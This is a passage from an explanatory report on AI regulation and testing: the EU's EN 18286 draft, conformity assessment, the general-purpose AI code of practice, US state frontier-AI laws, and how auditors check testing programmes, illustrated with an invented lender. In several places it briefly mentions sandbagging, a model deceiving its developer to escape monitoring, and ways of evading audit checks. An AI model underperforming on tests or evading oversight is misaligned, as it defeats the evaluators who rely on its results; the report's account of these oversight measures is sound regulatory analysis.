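CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), was meant to cover all 13 elements of the quality management system in Article 17, the duty in Article 72 to monitor systems after release, and the basic duty in Article 11 to prepare technical documentation before release. The presumption of conformity for risk management applies only if the provider has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The final standard may differ in its details, but the draft shows what a quality management system involves.

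Clause 5.3 of the draft requires top management to assign responsibilities and define who may make decisions about each AI system. It must make one specific role accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that reduce risk. At the lender, the head of lending accepts most risks and the chief risk officer countersigns exceptions, so the lender would have to decide which of them holds this role. The clause does not require the people who validate a system to be independent of those who built it, so the lender's separation of these jobs goes further than the draft.

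Clause 8.4 covers verification and validation. Test plans must contain numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for accepting a result, and describe the test conditions well enough for someone to repeat the test. They must also cover foreseeable misuse, such as an underwriter approving the assistant's refusals without reading the files. The provider decides how often to validate the system, but must validate it before release, even for modifications too small to need a new legal assessment. A revised prompt would therefore need validation before the lender put it into service.

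Clause 9.3 requires the provider to manage planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones, which would presumably include a supplier's unannounced update. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Extending the assistant from personal loans to mortgages might well qualify.

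The draft also lets providers describe some changes in advance, much as the FDA does for medical devices. The documentation can set out the expected effect on performance, the tests and their limits, and the combined effect of the planned changes. The lender's plan for adopting newer dated versions of the same model would fit this approach, provided it was part of the first assessment.

Under clause 9.4, monitoring starts at release and continues until the system is no longer in use. It must draw on feedback from inside and outside the organisation, including from people the system affects. The provider must define when a result breaches its quality objectives, considering single events, repeated events and gradual declines where relevant. The lender could treat a single explanation that cites a prohibited ground as a breach, but investigate overruled recommendations only when their rate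 rises above an agreed level.

A refusal based on religion might also be a "serious incident", because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The lender would then have to notify the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, even if the developers had already added the file to the test suite and repaired the prompt.

### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

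ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. Companies can pay an outside body to certify that they follow it. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, whereas EN 18286 concerns whether the provider's procedures keep each AI system in line with the Act.

In *EN 18286*, a webinar for the British standards and certification company BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compared the two standards and found a large overlap in general management, including planning, staff competence, documentation and reviews. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse much of that work. But they found that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent for the Act's requirements on compliance strategy, serious-incident reports or communication with authorities, and that organisations can choose which of its controls to apply. This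 is BSI's own assessment, and BSI sells certification, but the structure of the two standards supports the main distinction.

In the general ISO vocabulary, quality depends on meeting the needs of customers and other interested parties, whereas in EN 18286 it means complying with regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under EN 18286, an assistant that processed applications quickly and pleased the underwriters would still fail on quality if it discriminated against applicants.

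A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 could show a regulator that the lender manages AI in an organised way. It would not create a presumption that the assistant complies with the Act, because the Official Journal does not cite that standard for this purpose.

### The standards that are still missing

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems. The drafts still in development included standards on:

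- risk management, for Article 9
- data quality, for Article 10, with a supporting standard on bias
- logging, transparency and human oversight, for Articles 12 to 14
- accuracy and robustness, for Article 15
- cybersecurity, also for Article 15

CEN-CENELEC's draft mentions another unfinished standard, on ways to evaluate systems that process language, which would be especially useful to the lender.

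Articles 9 and 15, which have the most direct requirements for test results, therefore have no harmonised standard of their own. If the lender follows EN 18286, authorities can presume that it has proper procedures for setting thresholds, but not that 95% is high enough for income or that 200 files are enough. Under the draft, a provider that uses its own methods must document and justify them, with objective evidence that the system meets each requirement. The lender could explain how many wrong incomes its underwriters can correct and how uncertainty in the score affected its choice of threshold.

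National guidance may also help. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a chapter on the accountability framework, but following the guideline does not bring the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does.

### Who checks that a system complies

Before release, every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Most providers of listed uses assess their own systems, and the Act does not require deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to undergo a conformity assessment. One slide from Naderi and colleagues wrongly states that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will have to undergo a third-party assessment.

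Credit assessment is one of the listed uses for which the provider does its own conformity assessment. Under Annex VI, the lender checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the assistant meets the other requirements. It also checks that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The lender then signs a declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it.

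Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment. These include remote facial recognition, systems that categorise people by physical characteristics, and emotion recognition. Providers that have fully applied harmonised standards covering the requirements can either assess their systems themselves or use a notified body, an organisation designated to assess products. Without such standards or equivalent EU specifications, they must use a notified body. The unfinished standards therefore affect who checks these systems as well as how providers test them.

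For regulated products such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. This often involves a notified body, but under the European Union's amending regulation, adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require one. If the product law lets manufacturers assess themselves when they apply harmonised standards, they may still do so, but only if they also apply harmonised standards or official EU specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Most of the harmonised standards for the Act do not exist yet.

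Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and continues to supervise the quality system after approving it. Naderi and colleagues explain that the body can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out suitable tests itself.

Self-assessment gives the lender more freedom but creates a conflict of interest, because the organisation that wants to release the assistant also decides whether it complies. The authorities (for a bank, normally the financial supervisor) can inspect the documentation later, but a mistake could affect thousands of applicants before anyone outside the lender checks. The lender should therefore have its independent validator review the conformity assessment, even though the Act does not require this.

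### The delay and its critics

The Act originally applied these duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The main argument for the delay was that providers lacked the standards they needed. The European Commission had requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union argues that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. This is reasonable, since a company that built its own test methods in 2026 might have had to replace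 them when the standards appeared.

The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (A&O Shearman, 2026) notes that the final regulation sets fixed dates instead. Providers can therefore plan for a firm deadline, but the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards on risk and accuracy are late again.

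Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, an essay published in September, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and concludes that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo had previously criticised the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems.

This is largely right for testing. The regulation left Articles 9 and 15 and Annex IV unchanged, and its only change to Article 17 was to extend the allowance for smaller providers to somewhat larger companies. It changed more elsewhere, for instance by moving AI in machinery to separate rules and allowing the Commission to limit some duties where product laws already give equivalent protection. Whether the testing duties should have been lighter is a separate question. Someone who thinks applicants need this protection could welcome that the duties survived but object that people must wait another 16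 months for them.

The delay may also give some providers a reason to release systems early. Under the amended Article 111, a system in service before 2 December 2027 generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The lender could put the assistant into service in November 2027 and try to leave it unchanged, but the supplier may withdraw the rented model at a few weeks' notice. A replacement would probably count as a significant change, although the regulation does not define how large a change must be. The lender would then need a compliant testing programme before using the new version.

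## What the rules for the most capable models require of testing

The company that trains the lender's rented model may have testing duties, because lawmakers have begun to regulate the most capable general-purpose models regardless of how customers use them. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", and a code of practice explains how. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The lender has no duties under these rules because it doesn't train such models, but the rules affect what its supplier must test and publish.

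### What the EU's code means by a rigorous test

Systemic risks are those that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the EU. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can assess them. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

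Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose the lender's supplier tests its model's hacking ability on 20 simulated company networks, and the model breaks into 12. (The supplier's figures, like the lender's, are invented.)

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test setting and free from methodological flaws that could undermine it. The supplier might read the transcripts to find attacks that failed only because a simulated server crashed, check that the model wasn't trained on the solutions, and repeat the test under different conditions. It should also report the uncertainty. By the Wilson formula, 12 successes in 20 attempts give an interval of 39% to 78%, so the test can't establish whether the model would succeed more than half the time on similar networks.

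External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. If the simulated networks have no security staff, a result of 12 out of 20 may exaggerate the danger to a real company. Samwald and colleagues suggest documenting how varied the test setting is and how it differs from the real world.

Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The supplier could ask an outside team to repeat the test, or securely share the code and data with the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. A reproducible result can still be wrong, since a faulty grading program will give everyone the same incorrect score.

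Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed these three qualities, along with portability, when no standards yet existed for evaluating general-purpose models. The code turns the three qualities into commitments but sets no minimum number of test items and no limit on the margin of error.

A dangerous model can also score low because testers did not bring out its full ability. Signatories must therefore prompt and equip the model at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it would. For example, if criminals could connect the model to hacking tools, signatories must test it with such tools. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

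The code covers more than the official guidance on automated benchmarks does. It includes propensities as well as capabilities, and requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. If the supplier's case for release depends on a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for hacking help, the supplier must also test how well that safeguard resists attack.

### Evaluation teams and outside evaluators

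An evaluation team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues accept evidence of this including a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published and widely used test method, or three years' work in the field. A team testing for biological risk would need someone who understands biology as well as someone who can run a language model.

The team must also have adequate access to the model. Depending on the test, this can include its internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. A team that tests only the public version may measure how often the model refuses to help, and learn little about what it could do if someone bypassed the safeguards.

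Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time to design, run and analyse an evaluation for most risks and methods. That is about a quarter of the roughly 110 days between major model releases. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to find software faults that lower the scores.

In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the signatory and free to reach their own conclusions. They receive the same kind of access and resources as the internal team. The signatory may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which stops it from learning the questions and preparing its next model for them.

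A company needs an outside evaluator unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the company searched early and still could not appoint anyone qualified. If it could not appoint anyone, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

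### When a developer must test again

A signatory must carry out a full assessment before releasing a model. It must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to think its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and OpenAI's framework includes the same rule. Such grounds include further training, serious incidents, near misses, access to new tools, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. When the signatory itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

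For its most capable models, the company must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months, subject to the exemptions that OpenAI has copied into its own framework. A full assessment does not have to repeat parts of an earlier one that are still appropriate.

Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a set amount of training or before letting more people use the model. These tests need not meet Appendix 3, so a company can run them often and cheaply. They are useful as an early warning, but a reassuring score from one is weaker evidence than the same score from a full evaluation.

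### What the AI Office sees and can enforce

A signatory's report to the AI Office must contain all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and describe how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal a common fault but will often miss a less common one. If a grading error affects 10% of the transcripts, five samples have only about a 41% chance of including an affected transcript, compared with more than 99% for 50 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should probably do so whenever a result is close to a threshold.

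The public sees much less, because a company must publish a summary of its report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). With access to a model, officials can check a company's results themselves instead of relying on what the company has recorded, which is all a request for information can produce.

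Providers don't have to sign the code and may show compliance in other ways. A company that follows it fully still gets no presumption of conformity, because the code is not a harmonised standard. Samwald and colleagues write in the code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore accept that a provider had followed every step and still find that its tests did not meet the legal duty. This seems sensible, since someone has to judge whether the access was "adequate" and the methods "state of the art".

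### The common template of the state laws

The three American laws follow one template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the testing duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

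These laws deal with catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the EU's systemic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. Political manipulation, one of the EU code's four risks, is not on the list.

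California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews the results before it releases a model or uses one extensively itself. Whenever the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part.

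The California law does not prescribe any test or require an outside check. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Each company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law applies from 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

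New York imposes nearly the same duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", which may make vague promises harder to defend. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the summaries on internal use every three months, unless it agrees to another schedule. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

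In all three states, developers must report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion protects companies that look hard for deception, though it also means the public may learn of a worrying test result only from a summary.

### Illinois's annual audit

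Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes beyond the other two laws by requiring annual outside audits. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a statement with the state about their ownership and contacts. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework and hire an auditor, though a company that qualifies later has 90 days before it needs an auditor.

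The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these rules for the audit:

- Independence: neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on condition of a particular result.
- Access: the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes or copies.
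- Content: the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the internal controls. The report must also name the audit staff and describe the methods and any conflicts of interest.
- Retention: the developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.
- Publication: within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

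The required details on staff and conflicts of interest would fill a gap, because few evaluation reports disclose them. But state officials are also entitled only to a redacted report. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a slow one could leave the public waiting well into the following year.

The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rules | Content of tests | Frequency | Outside check | Disclosure |
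|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026) | At least four named risks, with valid and reproducible tests | Before release and after material changes, with updates every six months for the most capable models | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | Detailed report to the AI Office, and a public summary where necessary |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | As the developer's framework provides, with results published at each major release | None required | Public framework and summaries of results |
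| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer describes in detail | As the developer's framework provides, with results published at each major release | None required | Public framework and summaries of results |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | As the developer's framework provides, with a yearly audit | An independent auditor checks compliance | Public framework, summaries of results and a redacted audit report |

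### How a developer could comply with weak tests

Suppose the supplier never tests its model on the simulated networks. Its framework instead classifies the model as dangerously capable of hacking only if it correctly answers at least 90% of 50 multiple-choice questions about network security. The model answers 42 correctly (84%), so the supplier publishes the result and releases the model.

This test is poor because answering questions about hacking is different from breaking into a network, and this model could break into 12 networks out of 20. Even as a measure of knowledge, the score has an interval of 71% to 92%, so the model's true rate could be above the threshold. Yet the supplier would probably have complied with the testing rules in California and New York, because it published a framework, followed it and summarised the result.

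An Illinois auditor might also confirm that the supplier had complied, because the audit covers compliance with the framework and disclosure rules. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or judge whether 50 questions are enough. An auditor could criticise the test when assessing internal controls, but a company can have excellent controls and still use a bad test.

The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the supplier claimed that its model could not carry out a cyberattack, the attorney general might challenge the claim. But the ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a supplier that had never run the harder test could rely on this exception. A $1 million penalty may not deter a rich company either, since it is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company the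 testing duties cover.

This weak test would probably not meet the EU code's requirements, because multiple-choice questions do not match what a real attacker would do with the model. The code's rules for similarly safe models have a different weakness. To qualify as similarly safe, a new model must score no higher than a reference model on "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from small differences, and the company must know of no other reason to expect more risk. The reference can be a model that went on sale before the code appeared, even if it never had a full assessment under the code.

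If both models score 98% on a saturated benchmark, the new one could still be far more capable than the other. Samwald and colleagues require the benchmarks to be state of the art and the company to allow a wide safety margin, which should rule out the most obvious cases. But the company makes the first judgement, and if it is wrong, the model may get no outside evaluation before or after release.

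### The argument over mandatory outside testing

California and New York considered outside audits but left them out of their laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original New York bill required them and that California's expert working group on AI policy recommended them. Another bill in the New York State Senate would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act. The verifier would check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so the bill would have the same weakness as the Illinois audit.

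Supporters argue that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Daily Herald reported that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel.

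*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances. Like other supporters of audits, the group wants outsiders to have access to a developer's internal systems, and it welcomes steps in California and Virginia towards registering or licensing auditors. It argues that auditors have a strong reason to be honest because a single fraud can destroy their reputation, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts.

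Arthur Andersen's collapse also shows the limits of reputation, because it came only after investors had relied on the accounts the firm had audited. Accountants have detailed standards for what a company must report, whereas the state laws let each AI developer choose its own tests. An AI auditor could therefore be honest and still approve a weak testing programme.

Outside testing takes developers time and money and can expose their trade secrets. An evaluator may also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which would be dangerous if stolen. The laws partly address these concerns by exempting companies below $500 million in revenue from most duties, allowing redactions and letting developers control how auditors handle documents. However, restrictions on auditors' notes and copies could make it harder for them to check a complicated result or defend a critical finding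 later.

Another objection is that few outsiders are qualified to test for these risks and the methods are still immature. The EU code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator suggests that its drafters took the shortage seriously. But waiting for the methods to mature would leave developers checking themselves, so it is probably better to require outside testing where qualified evaluators exist and make companies explain the lack of it where they don't.

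The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society group, argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring different expertise. But it warns that evaluations that measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. This difficulty also affects internal tests, so requiring an outsider to run a test removes one source of bias but doesn't make the test valid.

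### Proposals for federal law

The Center for Democracy and Technology found proposals for outside assessment in federal bills, executive actions and industry plans as well as in the states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. This would go well beyond the Illinois audit, since evaluators would examine the models and officials could act on the findings.

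David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes companies shaping regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This is a reasonable concern about any rule a leading company proposes, but outside testing could still find dangerous models. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on small rivals with a revenue threshold like the one in the state laws.

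A federal law could replace the state rules or exist alongside them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York also let developers substitute an approved federal rule for the state's incident-reporting rules. Illinois allows a federal rule to stand in for its whole Act, but only if the rule requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could still override the state laws, and unless it required audits itself, developers would no longer have to hire an auditor.

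## How auditors check a testing programme

While an evaluator measures how an AI system behaves, an auditor checks whether other people can rely on an organisation's measurements and on the decisions it based on them. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, but other organisations may need an audit sooner because an investor, insurer or business partner wants independent confirmation of their claims.

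Suppose the lender has grown and now uses AI in a dozen products. Last year its staff made 400 release decisions, counting every new model, prompt and lending policy. It hires an outside auditor to report whether it followed its own release procedure. (All figures for the lender and its audit are invented.)

### From criteria to evidence

The auditor first sets the criteria, which must be definite enough for two auditors to reach the same verdict from the same records. "The lender tests its AI responsibly" would not do. The auditor settles on four criteria for each release:

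- The tester ran the suite on the exact version that went into service.
- The head of lending set the thresholds before the run.
- The validator cleared the version.
- An authorised person signed the decision before the release.

These criteria cover procedure, but accepted criteria for the quality of the tests themselves are harder to find. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says she always has to help clients define good performance because there are no clear standards. This fits the tests to the product, but it also gives clients a say in the standard they have to meet and makes two firms' results hard to compare.

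Next, the auditor checks the design of each control by asking whether it would work if everyone followed it. The lender's release software blocks any version without a validation report. In a test environment, the auditor submits a new prompt with last month's report attached, and the software accepts it because it checks only that a report exists, not that the report covers the new version. This is a design fault even if nobody has exploited it yet.

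A well-designed control can still lapse, for example when the validator goes on leave in August. An auditor who visits in December and watches one release learns only that the control worked that day, so the auditor needs records from the whole year.

The auditor should take the list of releases from the servers' log of what went into service, then check that each entry has an approval. The lender's list of approvals would not include a release that nobody approved.

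### What a random sample can find

Checking all 400 decisions would take too long, so the auditor draws 25 at random. If a share d of all decisions lack valid evidence, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − d)^n

With d = 10% and n = 25, this is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. The true chance is slightly higher, because the auditor never draws the same decision twice.

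| Share of decisions without valid evidence | Chance of finding at least one in 25 | Chance of finding at least one in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 70% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% |
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 25 is therefore likely to reveal a widespread failure but may miss a rare one. If all 25 decisions have valid evidence, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 11% of the year's decisions, or about 45 releases, lack it.

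If the auditor finds one decision without a validation report, the best estimate is that 4% of decisions have this fault, but the Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 20%. The auditor should look for the cause before drawing more decisions at random. If the validator was on leave that week, the auditor can check every release from the same period. Those checks may show how far the problem spread, but the auditor can't add them to the random sample to estimate the rate for the whole year.

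A random sample can miss rare but important releases. If 12 of the 400 were emergency releases, a sample of 25 would have a 46% chance of including none. Staff are most likely to skip a step in an emergency, so the auditor should check all 12 separately.

Even a perfect result in the sample doesn't show whether the tests were any good. All 25 decisions could have signed records, thresholds set in advance and a validator's clearance even if the suite contained no joint applications and the assistant handled them badly. To assess that, the auditor would have to add a criterion on the quality of the suite and bring in someone who understands lending. That person could read the test items, compare them with real applications and write some new items for the assistant to answer.

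### Rerunning some of the tests

An auditor can rerun a test by rescoring the saved answers or by generating new ones. Rescoring mainly checks the record. A scoring program that compares two incomes should give the same answers the same score every time, so if the new score differs from the recorded one, someone has changed the record, the answers or the program.

New answers need more careful interpretation. Suppose the lender recorded that 95 of 100 explanations named the deciding fact, just enough to pass. The auditor runs the same version again and gets 91, with seven explanations changing from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the second run does not show that the record is false. It does suggest that the lender's evidence for a true rate of 95% was weak,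 and the auditor should report that.

An audit depends heavily on the testing programme the organisation already has. If the supplier has withdrawn the model before the audit, only rescoring is possible. Agents are even harder to audit, because they can meet so many situations that a repeatable test is very difficult, Shea Brown, the head of an AI audit firm, tells Fathom. Unless the company has built a way to run one, an outside auditor can do little more than attack the agent or test its parts one at a time.

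### Saying how much confidence an audit supports

Auditors in other fields usually give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor reports finding nothing to suggest that the lender broke its procedure. Reasonable assurance requires enough work for the auditor to state that the lender followed it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels for developers of the most capable models.

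| Level | Duration | What the auditor may see | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its interface, and a few internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | More of the model's workings, safety documents, decision records and staff | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
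| 3. High | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring system itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus the hardware and unannounced visits | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The lender's audit most resembles level 2, where auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its decision records and ask staff how decisions are really made. At that level, auditors also compare statistical signatures of the model they tested and the one in service to confirm the two models are the same.

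Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. For example, a report on the lender's 400 decisions would provide little evidence about a release procedure introduced the following month.

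The levels are useful because the word "audited" alone could describe three weeks of testing or three years of access. The researchers acknowledge that the costs are very uncertain. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the market for audits growing. The proposal may still be sound, but someone outside the field should test whether audits at the higher levels find enough extra faults to justify their cost.

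### Who pays, who sees what and who may publish

Most auditors depend financially on the companies they audit. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

A fixed fee stops an auditor's pay from depending on its findings, but the auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that specialises in frontier developers would struggle to stay below this limit because there are so few of them. Even with five equal clients, each would provide 20% of its fees.

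Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are also small, which makes them more vulnerable to pressure. Developers could pay into a common fund, with a separate body assigning the auditors. This would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract, but the assigning body would itself need protection from the industry.

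Brundage and colleagues also propose that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Many experts hold shares in AI companies, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. The researchers would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. This seems a fair compromise while the field is small, provided team members with shares do not write the conclusions.

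OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to work inside the company. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, describes the terms of its agreement in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Question | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Transluce's six-week pilot |
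|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Preferably not the audited company, and never according to the result | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Who chooses the tests? | The auditor sets the measures and criteria | Transluce reviews selected OpenAI tests and can run some of its own |
| What may the auditor see? | Whatever the level of assurance requires, with unjustified refusals counting against the company | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
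| Who may publish? | The company can correct factual errors, but may not influence the conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish no results on models used only inside the company |

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Transluce will tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and will document its working conditions under AEF-1.

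These terms are much better than a secret contract. The most serious restriction is probably the ban on publishing results about internal models, because a company's newest and most capable models may not have been released. The public would then learn only about the safer models that Transluce had examined.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. But Transluce calls the pilot a first step and intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

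Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors during training, in tests or in use by OpenAI's staff. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers could mistake a narrow study for a general clearance.

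According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it needs a limit, such as the 30 business days in the EU's code of practice.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on employees who feel free to answer questions. In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published a letter to the company's oversight bodies. Part of the dispute concerned contact with METR.

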